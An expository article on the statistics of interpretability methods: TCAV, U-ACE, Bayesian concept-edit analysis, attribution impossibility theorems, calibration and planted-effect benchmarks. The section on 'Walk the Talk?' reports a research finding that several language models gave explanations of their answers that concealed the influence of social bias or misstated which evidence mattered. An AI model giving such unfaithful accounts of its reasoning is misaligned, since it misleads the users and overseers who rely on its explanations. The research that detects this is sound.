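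Ordinary TCAV is overconfident about weak slopes, while averaging over batches is underconfident because each vector uses only a fifth of the pictures. The values in the last column come from Φ(S/(τ√(r − 1))), where r is the number of batches. Schnoor and colleagues prove that training one vector on all the pictures and applying this formula gives the same average score as using separate batches, with no more variance. For an image with a true slope of zero, the variance is about a third lower. The proof assumes that the vectors are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix, so the result may not hold exactly if the matrix is estimated. If the assumptions hold, analysts don't need to divide the pictures as Wenkmann and Garreau advise, since that advice is based on comparing averaging only with a single set of all-or-nothing votes.

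The posterior probability doesn't remove all the instability. When the true slope is zero, S/τ follows a standard normal distribution, so Φ(S/τ) is uniform between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary vote, and stays at 1/12 however many pictures the analyst adds. One neutral image in ten will get a probability above 90%. This instability remains because the flat prior rules out a slope of exactly zero. A spike-and-slab prior would let evidence of neutrality build up as the sample grows. With a fixed α, the vote would settle at one half, but it would no longer be a posterior probability.

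The class average of the posterior probabilities is the expected share of images with a positive true slope, so a class score of 0.9 still doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that the concept matters. That score can arise when the analyst is 90% sure of a positive slope on every image, or when the analyst is certain that the slope is positive on nine images in ten and negative on the rest. In the first case, if all the gradients are parallel, the true share is either 100% or zero, even though the expected share is 90%.

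Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species, three versions of the network, and 40, 160 or 400 pictures per vector. They drew 250 sets of pictures for each setting. For every method, including ordinary TCAV, the variance of the class score fell as the number of pictures grew, though generally more slowly than the variance of the vector. This result is more favourable to ordinary TCAV than the plateau Wenkmann and Garreau found, and it suggests that the problem's severity depends on how many images are borderline. The new votes barely changed the ranking of the concepts.

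They checked the probabilities against the sign of the slope along a reference vector estimated from much more data. The posterior version did best when the reference compared all pictures with an attribute, pooled across species, to all pictures without it. But some attributes are more common in some species, so the pooled vector may partly represent species. When a second reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, the more cautious formula that imitates batches generally did better. For some versions of the method, the error relative to this second reference grew slightly as the number of pictures increased, because the systematic difference between the two vectors remained. The posterior is therefore a probability about the slope along the vector that the sampling procedure converges to, not about what would happen if the bird's attribute changed.

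### How U-ACE includes errors in the concepts

TCAV needs a labelled set of images for each concept, which is impractical with thousands of candidate concepts. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduced U-ACE, which needs only a name for each concept and a set of unlabelled images. U-ACE uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to estimate how strongly each image shows a concept.

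Let θ be the angle between CLIP's representations of an image and of the concept's name. The network under study may encode the concept differently from CLIP, or not at all. U-ACE therefore finds the direction in the network's own activations that best reproduces CLIP's scores across the images, and expresses the remaining disagreement as a second angle, γ. The true activation should then lie between cos(θ + γ) and cos(θ − γ). Expanding these gives

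m = cos θ cos γ

u = sin θ sin γ

where m is the estimated activation and u is its error bound. If cos θ is 0.25 and the network encodes the concept well, with cos γ = 0.9, the activation is 0.23 ± 0.42. If cos γ is only 0.2, it is 0.05 ± 0.95. The bound assumes that a rotation can translate between the two models' representations. U-ACE also measures γ on the images used to find the best direction, so a small set of images can make the fit look better than it is.

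The second step is a linear regression of the network's output for one class on the concept activations. The weight w of each concept is its importance. Piratla and colleagues want weights that keep the prediction nearly constant when the activations vary within their error bounds, and they express this requirement as a prior:

w_k ~ N(0, λ/ε_k²)

Here ε_k is the average error bound of concept k over all the images, and λ sets the overall strength of the prior. A larger error bound makes the prior tighter around zero. Let C be the matrix of activations, with a row for each concept and a column for each image, Y the list of outputs, and β the precision of the regression error. The posterior for the weights is normal, with covariance matrix Σ and mean μ:

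Σ⁻¹ = βCCᵀ + (1/λ) diag(ε₁², ε₂², …)

μ = βΣCY

The software chooses λ and β by maximum likelihood, so the data determine the strength of the prior, much as in empirical Bayes. It then sets small weights to zero to make the explanation easier to read.

### Can a poorly measured concept look certainly unimportant?

With a single concept, the posterior reduces to

mean = βΣmy / (βΣm² + ε²/λ)

variance = 1 / (βΣm² + ε²/λ)

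where the sums run over the images. A larger error bound ε increases the denominator of both expressions. The mean moves towards zero, as one would expect, but the variance also shrinks. The method therefore becomes more certain about a concept's weight when it measures the concept less accurately.

Suppose two concepts have the same activations and outputs, so ordinary regression gives each a weight of 1. Let βΣm² = 4 and λ = 0.04.

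| | Average error bound 0.1 | Average error bound 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Posterior mean | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 95% credible interval | −0.01 to 1.89 | −0.24 to 0.64 |

If both concepts have a true weight of 1, the interval for the poorly measured concept excludes 1. When the images provide no information about that concept, its posterior equals the prior, with a mean of zero and an interval of only ±0.49.

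This happens because the prior expresses a wish for stable predictions, not a belief that concepts which are hard to recognise have little effect. A noise model would treat the error differently. If the true activation equals m plus an independent error with standard deviation u, the output follows

y | w ~ N(wm, 1/β + w²u²)

Measurement error now makes the output less predictable for any given non-zero weight w, and the prior on w does not change with u. So if nobody can measure a concept, the posterior on its weight would usually stay wide.

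Piratla and colleagues ran a simulation that bears on this worry. A network separated red and green images from blue and white ones, and they removed red or green images from the set used for the explanation. Most other methods then gave the missing colour the wrong importance. U-ACE gave it a large uncertainty, and the difference between red and green was not statistically significant. So U-ACE's uncertainty can reflect missing information. But its posterior can be wide only if the prior is wide, which requires a small error bound relative to λ. The simulation doesn't test a concept with a large error bound and a real effect.

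A second test compared the error bounds with the actual error rates of classifiers trained to recognise 215 concepts from the network's activations. The reported cosine similarity was 0.36 for U-ACE, 0.06 for a method that learns the noise from the data, and −0.13 for repeated sampling. (These figures may be correlations, since sampling variances and error rates cannot be negative and so cannot have a negative cosine similarity.) Of the 80 concepts with the smallest error bounds, about 42 were also among the 80 easiest to recognise, compared with an expected 30 for a random list. The error bounds therefore partly reflect how hard a concept is to recognise, but they are an input to the prior, and this test did not assess the width of the posterior.

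The other experiments mostly evaluate rankings. For a network that classifies scenes, Piratla and colleagues ranked 730 concepts by each method and compared the rankings with one from a regression on human labels. They divided each rank by the number of concepts and averaged the differences over the top 20 concepts in the human-label ranking. On the ADE20K image collection, the average difference was 0.09 for U-ACE and 0.39 for an ordinary Bayesian regression without the special prior. On the PASCAL collection, the figures were 0.11 and 0.40. The prior helps, although some of the gain may come from discarding small weights, since a sparse regression without this prior reached 0.16 on ADE20K and 0.18 on PASCAL.

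U-ACE's rankings also changed less between the two collections, by 0.19 compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the other methods. As with BayLIME, a strong prior may partly explain this stability. The regression on human labels changed by 0.41, so it is an uncertain standard of comparison. On the bird photographs, TCAV came closer to the human labels than U-ACE did, but it had the advantage of labelled examples for each concept.

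U-ACE did well at finding known spurious features, such as snow in pictures of dog sleds. It ranked a known spurious feature among the top 50 of 2,020 words for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for two other methods that use CLIP. This is useful for debugging, but the count gives little information about false alarms or the features that U-ACE ranks low.

In all these rankings, a concept's importance is the posterior mean of its weight divided by the posterior standard deviation. A value near zero can therefore mean either that the concept has no effect or that its effect is too uncertain to determine. Piratla and colleagues describe near-zero importance as the intended result for rare or missing concepts. Their experiments do not measure how often the credible intervals contain the true weights, so they leave this ambiguity largely unresolved.

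An analyst can at least detect the problem by comparing the posterior variance with the prior variance. In the table above, the posterior variance is 6% of the prior variance for the well-measured concept and 80% for the other. At 80%, most of the apparent certainty comes from the prior, so the analyst should report the concept's importance as unknown.

### Sharing information between concepts

Language models allow a more direct approach, because an analyst can often change a concept by rewriting the text. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses such edits to check whether language models' explanations of their answers mention the concepts that actually influenced those answers. A second language model identifies the concepts in a question, assigns each to a category, and writes versions of the question in which one concept is changed or removed. The model under study then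 answers the original and edited questions repeatedly, because its answers vary between attempts.

Repeated answers to one question give a noisy estimate of each concept's effect. Suppose a model chooses answer A in 20 of 50 attempts at the original question and in 30 of 50 attempts after a concept in the question is edited. The log-odds of A, ln[p/(1 − p)], rise by 0.81, with a standard error of 0.41. This is modest evidence of an effect, and an analyst who tests hundreds of concepts will see many differences of this size by chance.

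Matton and colleagues analyse the answers with multinomial logistic regression, which extends this calculation to questions with several possible answers. In simplified notation, the probability of answer a after an edit to concept j is proportional to

exp(c_a + b_ja)

where c_a describes the answers to the original question and b_ja is the change due to the edit. The model is hierarchical, which means that it learns the prior for these changes from the data at the same time as the changes themselves. The prior for a concept in category k is

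b_ja ~ N(0, σ_k²)

All the concepts in a category share the same σ_k. Each concept has its own effect, but the typical size of the effects in its category determines how much its estimate shrinks. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it falls between estimating every effect separately (no pooling) and giving all the concepts in a category the same effect (complete pooling). The prior mean is zero, so one edit can make an answer more likely while another in the same category makes it less likely.

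In the example above, treating the estimated change in log-odds as approximately normal gives a posterior mean of 0.70 in a category with σ_k = 1 and 0.16 in one with σ_k = 0.2. The same 100 answers therefore lead to quite different conclusions depending on the effects of the other concepts in the category.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions from BBQ, which is designed to reveal social bias, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. They found that some explanations concealed the influence of social bias on answers to the BBQ questions, and that some were misleading about which evidence had affected answers to the medical questions. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these findings may not hold for current systems. The statistical method doesn't depend on the model and could be applied to newer ones.

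### How the choice of categories affects the result

On one dataset, the researchers merged 40 concept categories into three. This makes statistical sense because a small category gives little information about its own σ_k. If there were 120 concepts, each with a single effect, 40 equal categories would leave only three effects for estimating each σ_k. The standard error of σ_k would then be about 41% of its value, even if the effects were known exactly. With three equal categories, it would be about 11%.

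But merging assumes that effects in the new category have similar sizes. Suppose a merged category contains ten concepts from a group with σ_k = 1 and 90 from a group with σ_k = 0.2. The overall variance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136, so the shared σ_k is about 0.37. For the estimated change of 0.81, the posterior mean is now 0.36, whichever group the concept came from. This is about half the value under the first group's own prior and more than twice the value under the second group's.

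The error is a particular problem when comparing categories. If concepts about a person's identity have large effects and are merged with many concepts that have almost none, the model will understate the influence of identity. To check for this, an analyst can fit the model with both the original and the merged categories and report any conclusion that changes. Another option is to keep the original categories and add a level to the model, in which their σ_k values come from a common distribution. The estimates for small categories would then also use data from the other categories, without all the σ_k having to be equal.

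### A measure of effect that is never negative

Matton and colleagues measure the size of an effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answers before and after an edit. If p_a and q_a are the probabilities of answer a in the two cases, the divergence is

D = Σ p_a ln(p_a/q_a)

This measure combines changes in all the answers into a single number, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Uncertainty about the answers therefore always makes the measure's posterior mean positive.

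Suppose that the model chooses A in 25 of 50 attempts both before and after an edit. The estimated change in log-odds is exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.4. With σ_k = 1, the posterior for the change b is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.138. For small changes in a two-answer question, the divergence is approximately

D ≈ p(1 − p)b²/2

The posterior mean of b² is the posterior variance of b, so the posterior mean of D is 0.25 × 0.138/2, or about 0.017. That is close to the divergence of 0.020 for a real shift from 50% to 60%, even though the answers show no change. The 95% credible interval, about 0.00002 to 0.09, excludes zero, as it would for any data under a prior without a spike at zero.

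The problem shrinks as the number of answers grows. With 5,000 answers to each version instead of 50, the posterior mean in this example would be about 0.0002. The problem also matters less when comparing concepts, because adding the same amount to every effect would not change their order or their correlation with what the explanations mention. But the amount added is larger for concepts with fewer answers or a wider prior, so some concepts can appear more influential only because their estimates are less precise.

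To decide whether a concept has an effect, an analyst can choose the smallest divergence that matters before seeing the results, then report the posterior probability that the divergence exceeds it. In the example, the probability that D exceeds 0.02 is about 28%, so the posterior gives little support for a shift as large as ten percentage points. The analyst can also ask the original question twice as many times, split the answers at random into two groups, and analyse one group as if it came from an edited question. The divergence between the groups shows how large a value the method produces when nothing has changed. If the direction of the effect matters, the analyst should report the posterior for b, which can be negative and is centred on zero when the answers show no difference.

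## Can a precisely measured score still be uninformative?

Sampling ten thousand feature orders would estimate the Shapley value of x₁ in the model x₁x₂ almost exactly, but that value would still be only half the effect of setting x₁ to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, nobody can guarantee that a high score makes an effect more probable without knowing more about the model.

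### What the theorem states

The methods in this family have two properties. The first, completeness, now applies to a whole distribution of baselines X′ instead of a single one:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

The second, linearity, means that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists another common requirement, that a feature gets a score of zero if it has no influence on the output. Integrated Gradients also meets this requirement, as does SHAP under the marginal rule.

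Together, these requirements fix the scores of any model that adds up separate functions of single features, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Feature i gets

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(X′ᵢ)]

This score compares the function's value at the actual input with its average over the baseline, so it does not depend on the function's slope near the input. Suppose an applicant has lived at one address for five years, and the baseline is equally likely to be 0 or 10 years. Here are the default probabilities from three possible models, each linear between the values shown.

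| Length of tenancy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 years (the applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 years | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The SHAP value of tenancy is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 in all three models, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 years also gives 0.30. These scores are exact, but one more year of tenancy raises the output by 0.10 in model A, lowers it by 0.10 in model B and leaves it unchanged in model C. If the same functions of other features were added to all three models, every feature would still have the same score in each model, so the other features' scores wouldn't help to tell the models apart.

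The two methods agree here because they share the same requirements, which tend to produce similar attributions, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows.

The theorem extends this example to any rule that looks at the scores for one input and answers yes or no to a question about the model, such as "does another year of tenancy raise the output?" The rule may include a coin toss. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all models in the class for which "yes" is correct, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all the others. There are two assumptions. The baseline must put some probability outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class must be rich enough for a model to behave in either way inside that neighbourhood and compensate outside it. Neural networks easily satisfy the second condition. Three ReLU units are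 enough for each model in the table. Under these assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The table contains the core of the argument. A rule receives the same scores from models A and B, so it answers "yes" with the same probability p for both. "Yes" is correct for A, so the sensitivity is at most p. "No" is correct for B, so the specificity is at most 1 − p. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" with probability p reaches this limit exactly, which is the sense in which the scores can be no better than guessing. (The paper swaps the usual labels for the two kinds of error. A false positive is a type I error and lowers specificity.)

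Bilodeau and colleagues published the theorem in its final form in 2024. It limits what a reader can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Later papers have misdescribed it as a proof that such properties cannot be combined. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, though SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

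### The theorem as a limit on the Bayes factor

The Bayes factor of a "yes" is the probability of that answer when it is correct divided by its probability when it is wrong:

BF = sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

By the theorem, sensitivity is at most 1 − specificity, so the ratio of the two is at most 1. A rule that detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it must also give a false alarm at least 80% of the time in some model that lacks it. If the reviewer knows only that the bank's model belongs to the class, a "yes" is not guaranteed to be evidence of the behaviour, and a prior probability of 10% may have to stay at 10%.

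However, the sensitivity and specificity in the theorem are worst cases over models, whereas a posterior averages over models. Under any prior over the class, the average probability of a "yes" is at least the worst-case sensitivity for models with the behaviour, and at most 1 − the worst-case specificity for the others. The ratio of sensitivity to 1 − specificity in the worst case is therefore a lower bound on the actual Bayes factor for a "yes". The theorem proves that this lower bound is never above 1 but gives no upper bound, so the actual Bayes factor could be 20.

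How large it is depends on how common models like B are. Suppose that in a share w of plausible models, the slope near the input is unrelated to the sign of the score and equally likely to be positive or negative. In the rest, the two signs always match. The Bayes factor of a positive score, for a positive slope against a negative one, is then

BF = (1 − w/2)/(w/2)

It is 19 if w is 10%, 3 if w is 50%, and 1 if w is 100%. The class contains models like B in all three cases, so the theorem applies equally to each.

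The reviewer now needs a prior for the shape of the model as well as for the size of its effects. More sampling does not help find w, because the exact scores of A and B are identical. Finding w requires intervening on models of this kind.

### What a reader has to know about the model

Some assumptions about the model are enough to make a score informative and others are not. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study this with sets of possible functions instead of probabilities. A reader knows that the model f belongs to a class F and has seen its output at one input, x₀. The functions in F that give the same output at x₀ form one set, and those that also give the same scores there form a smaller one. The scores are informative if the smaller set also has lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions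 in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 at n random points:

R_n(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢg(xᵢ)]

where σᵢ is the random label at point xᵢ. If the best match is as good after the reader has seen the scores as before, the model could still do almost anything elsewhere.

Gradients are uninformative in this sense for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Given a function that matches the labels, one can bend it in a tiny region around x₀ until it has the required gradient there, without changing its values at the other points. Gradients become informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly, but a bound on the slope alone is not enough.

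SHAP scores can also be uninformative, even though they depend on the model's behaviour over a much larger region. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match any labels using leaves so small that they avoid all those points. This makes the scores uninformative for deep trees, but they are informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough. The scores are uninformative even for sums of deep trees that each use a single feature, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in that case.

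Unlike a Bayesian definition, this one depends only on which functions are possible, not on how probable they are. Günther and colleagues give the example of nearly linear functions with tiny but steep wiggles. Such functions can have any gradient at any point, so the gradient is uninformative under this definition. But a reviewer with evidence that steep wiggles affect only 1% of inputs would still learn a lot from the gradient. Conversely, a score counts as informative if it reduces the complexity at all, even if the reduction is too small to matter for a lending decision.

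They conclude that a developer has to supply more than a score for a single input. The developer could disclose that the model is simple, or attest that the explanation stays nearly constant within a stated distance of the input. Scores for neighbouring inputs would distinguish the models in the tenancy example. At 4 and 6 years, the SHAP values are 0.20 and 0.40 for model A, but 0.40 and 0.20 for model B. But for each model, the two scores differ by the same amount as the two outputs, so the reviewer could have found this difference by running the model at 4 and 6 years.

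### How often scores mislead on average

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, on average over simple polynomials with normally distributed coefficients, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, an error rate of 25% gives a Bayes factor of 3, and an error rate of 50% gives a Bayes factor of 1. Under this prior, the scores are therefore weak evidence, but not necessarily worthless.

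The proof gives an error rate of about 29%, with all the errors in the same direction, and this imbalance affects the posterior. If half the models have a positive effect and all the errors are false positives, every model with a positive effect gets a positive score, but so do 57% of the others. A positive score therefore has a Bayes factor of only about 1.7, while a negative score rules out a positive effect. If the same error rate were split evenly, a score of either sign would have a Bayes factor of 2.5.

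A calculation with quadratics illustrates how much the error rate depends on the input and the baseline. Let f(x) = ax + bx², where a and b are independent standard normal variables, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. Then

score = ax + b(x² − 1/3)

slope = a + 2bx

Both are normal with mean zero, and if their correlation is ρ, their signs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

| Input | Baseline | Wrong sign | Bayes factor |
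|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 1 | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 1 | Fixed at 0 | 10% | 8.8 |

In the middle of the baseline, the score depends only on b and the slope only on a, so the score gives no information about the slope. At the edge, the same method gives substantial evidence about the slope. A reviewer can therefore be badly wrong if they apply an error rate from one baseline to another, or from typical applicants to unusual ones.

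Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, which may behave differently from random polynomials. They trained ten networks on each tabular or image dataset and tested the attribution methods on two tasks, recourse (finding which way to change a feature to move the output in a desired direction) and identifying spurious features. For each method, they plotted sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cut-off for the score varied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. The Bayes factor for a score that passes the cut-off is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, so a sensitivity of 25% with a false positive rate of 20% gives 1.25.

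These experiments are more relevant to a reviewer's prior than the worst-case theorem, since the networks came from ordinary training. But ten networks trained on the same data have a lot in common, so they provide many results about features but much less evidence about networks with other architectures or training data.

Results from language models vary just as much. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests whether changing the words that a method ranks highest flips a classifier's answer. Three language models each rewrote the words. The averages below are over all three models, for a gradient-based score and a fine-tuned classifier.

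| Dataset | Flipped, words ranked by gradient | Flipped, words ranked at random |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 68% | 22% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 75% | 36% |
| AG-News (news topics) | 19% | 18% |

The gradient score clearly finds influential words in film reviews but hardly improves on random choice for news topics. A reviewer who used the film results to interpret scores from a news classifier would be far too confident. The near-random result for news is a separate weakness from the one the theorem describes, because the theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and a score based on the size of the gradient is not complete.

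Attribution scores also perform weakly on average in more recent models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares scores from the attribution method RelP with the measured effects of removing (ablating) the scored items. The median rank correlation within a response was 0.18 for a version of Gemma 4 and 0.16 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. If scores and effects are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.18 means that the higher-scoring of two items in a response has the larger effect about 56% of the time, which is a Bayes factor of about 1.3. Integrated Gradients had stronger correlations, so the result does not apply to every attribution method.

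### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about populations of models. When features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Training can produce models of similar accuracy that rely on either feature, so retraining with a different random seed can reverse the ranking. They report such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

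Two scores can both be correct even when there is a reversal between them. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and a reviewer checking the one model in use can ignore models the bank never deployed. The instability matters if the reviewer wants to apply a score from this year's model to next year's retrained version.

Their solution is to average the scores over many retrained models. If Δ is the true average difference between two features and σ is its standard deviation across models, the number of models required is

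M = 2.71σ²/Δ²

The constant is 1.645², so the averaged ranking would still put the features in the wrong order about 5% of the time. With σ twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If the features are equally important, Δ is zero and averaging more models won't separate them, so the method reports a tie. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce and can misrepresent the deployed model, which may rely almost entirely on one of the two features. Caraker and colleagues verified their proofs by computer, which guards against logical errors, but several of the numerical results also depend on assumptions about training, for example that a feature's score is proportional to how often a tree ensemble splits on it.

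### Linear models and very small changes

The theorem does not apply if the reviewer knows that the model is linear, because a straight line cannot bend near the input and compensate elsewhere. The score is then

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[X′ᵢ])

If xᵢ differs from its baseline average, the reviewer can divide the score by the difference to get the weight wᵢ, and then calculate the effect of any change in xᵢ. A score of 0.30 for a feature 5 units above its baseline average means a weight of 0.06, so one more unit raises the output by 0.06.

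Even this weight can mislead someone who is asking about the world outside the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but receive non-zero importance from SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods. Suppose x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is a separate measurement of the same noise. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts the target perfectly. The weight of −1 on x₂ correctly describes how the output changes with x₂, although x₂ alone does not help predict the target.

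Gradients are the other exception. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient gives the direction of the effect by definition (unless it is zero), and Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly treat small changes separately. How small the change has to be depends on how fast the slope can vary. If the gradient is g and the slope changes by at most β per unit, then for a change of size h,

|f(x + h) − f(x) − gh| ≤ βh²/2

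The direction is therefore certain when h is less than 2|g|/β. If the gradient is 0.10 per year of tenancy and β is 0.05, one more year raises the output by 0.075 to 0.125, and the direction is certain for changes of less than four years.

A reviewer rarely knows β. For a ReLU network, β may have no finite value, since the slope can jump where two linear pieces meet. In model A, the gradient at five years gives the exact effect of one more year. Extrapolating it to five more years predicts that the output will rise by 0.50, but it falls by 0.30.

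### What direct queries cost

The reviewer can answer the question by running the model on the changed input, which requires no assumption about the model's shape. The reviewer needs 11 runs to find the effect of switching each of ten features for one applicant, one with the original entries and one for each switch. Averaging these effects over 100 applicants takes 1,100 runs.

Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more model evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for repeated evaluation of the model, and their example with ten features needs about 20,000 evaluations. With the same number, SHAP software could draw about 2,000 feature orders. If a feature's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.50, the sampling error would be about 0.011. Doubling the number of evaluations would only reduce this error to 0.008, whereas using the extra evaluations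 for direct queries would answer the reviewer's question more reliably.

Direct queries can still miss behavior between the points tested. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether any tenancy between 0 and 10 years pushes the predicted default probability above 0.60. If that happens over a share r of the range, n random evaluations all miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1%, about 300 evaluations reduce this probability to 5%, but they could easily miss a narrower spike. If the reviewer knows that the output never changes by more than 0.10 per year of tenancy, 101 evenly spaced evaluations determine it to within 0.005 everywhere in the range. Such a grid is practical for one feature at a time, but covering ten features jointly would take 101¹⁰ evaluations.

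For an image with 50,000 pixels, changing one pixel at a time takes 50,001 runs, while Integrated Gradients scores all the pixels with at most a few hundred gradient calculations. It then makes sense to use the scores to choose what to query, if some direct queries have shown that they are informative for that kind of network and question.

The intervention also has to be sensible. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* checks how often altered news texts are more improbable than 99% of the originals. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model and one gradient score, this happened 86% of the time when words were replaced with a mask symbol and 98% of the time when they were replaced with a symbol for unknown words. With two rewriting models and a third based on GPT-J, the share was about 5%. A query with masked words correctly measures the effect of masking,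 but the model may respond to the strangeness of the text as much as to the missing words. The bank has the same problem if it changes "changed address" to yes for someone whose file still shows 12 years of tenancy. The result is exact for that altered file, but the colleague who also changes the tenancy may be asking a more useful question.

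## How can the stated probabilities be checked?

Researchers who have too many interventions to run can still run a few and compare the results with the posteriors. The property to check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated effects turn out to exist. Of all the features to which a method gives an 80% probability of an effect, about 80% should have one, and about 95% of its 95% credible intervals should contain the exact effect. (The coverage tests of BayesLIME compared its intervals with a longer run of the same regression, so they did not check this.)

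Suppose a researcher has calculated the probability that each of thousands of network components has an effect above some minimum size. The researcher then intervenes on components drawn at random from three groups.

| Stated probability | Components tested | Components with an effect | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| About 40% | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| About 85% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

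The lowest probabilities are about right, but the others are too high. If 85% were correct, a sample of 50 would usually contain between 37 and 48 components with an effect, but the researcher found 30. The researcher can report 60% instead of 85%, but needs new interventions to check that figure, because it was calculated from the old ones.

### A Bayes factor from known cases

Cases with a known answer can also supply the Bayes factor directly, without a formula for the noise. A researcher collects some features that certainly have the effect and some that certainly do not, scores them all, and counts how many of each pass a cut-off:

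BF = share of real effects that pass / share of nulls that pass

If 80% of real effects and 10% of nulls pass the cut-off, the Bayes factor for passing is 8. With a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49, so a feature that passes has a 14% probability of having the effect. If 30% of nulls pass instead, the Bayes factor is only 2.7 and the probability is about 5%. With the 10% pass rate for nulls, a feature that fails has a Bayes factor of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, which lowers its probability from 2% to 0.45%.

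These counts reflect sampling error, approximation error and mismatch, whatever their distributions, provided that the known cases resemble the features in question. A usable estimate requires many cases. With 40 of 50 real effects and 5 of 50 nulls above the cut-off, the Bayes factor is again 8, but an approximate 95% interval runs from 3.4 to 19, and the probability could be from 7% to 28%. Most of that uncertainty arises because only five nulls scored above the cut-off. With 1,000 cases of each kind and the same proportions, the interval is 6.6 to 9.7.

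If none of the 50 nulls passes, the simple ratio is infinite. The rule used earlier for the validation team's record, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives pass rates of 41/52 for the real effects and 1/52 for the nulls, so the Bayes factor is 41.

A method can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose which features to test, as when it gives every feature in this example a probability of 2%. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the probabilities separate features with the effect from those without it. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a feature with the effect and 0 for one without, so lower is better. Giving every feature 2% scores 0.0196, while giving 14% to the features that pass and 0.45% to the rest scores 0.0177. The gain is small because, even with a Bayes factor of 8, most of the features that pass don't have the effect.

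### Planted effects

The bank can modify its own model to create cases where the true effect is known. If it sets every weight on the address entry to zero, the model ignores the entry, which gives a null case. If it then adds 0.10 to the output whenever "changed address" is yes, the entry has an effect of exactly 0.10 for every applicant.

Both cases may be too easy. SHAP recovers a separate additive term without systematic error, so it would find this planted effect more reliably than one that depends on other entries. If the bank instead planted a product of two entries, such as x₁x₂, SHAP with a baseline of zero would give the address entry only half the effect. The null case properly tests Shapley values under the conditional rule, but it can't test a gradient method, because a gradient method always gives an ignored entry zero.

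Language models require more elaborate test cases. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so researchers know which components carry out each step. InterpBench, a later collection of more realistic transformers with known circuits, is used to test whether a method locates the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether an AI agent can also explain what the components do.

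The result can depend on how researchers plant the effects. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions. When every feature was equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were far more common than others, as they are in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features. All four still reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction did not mean they had found the features.

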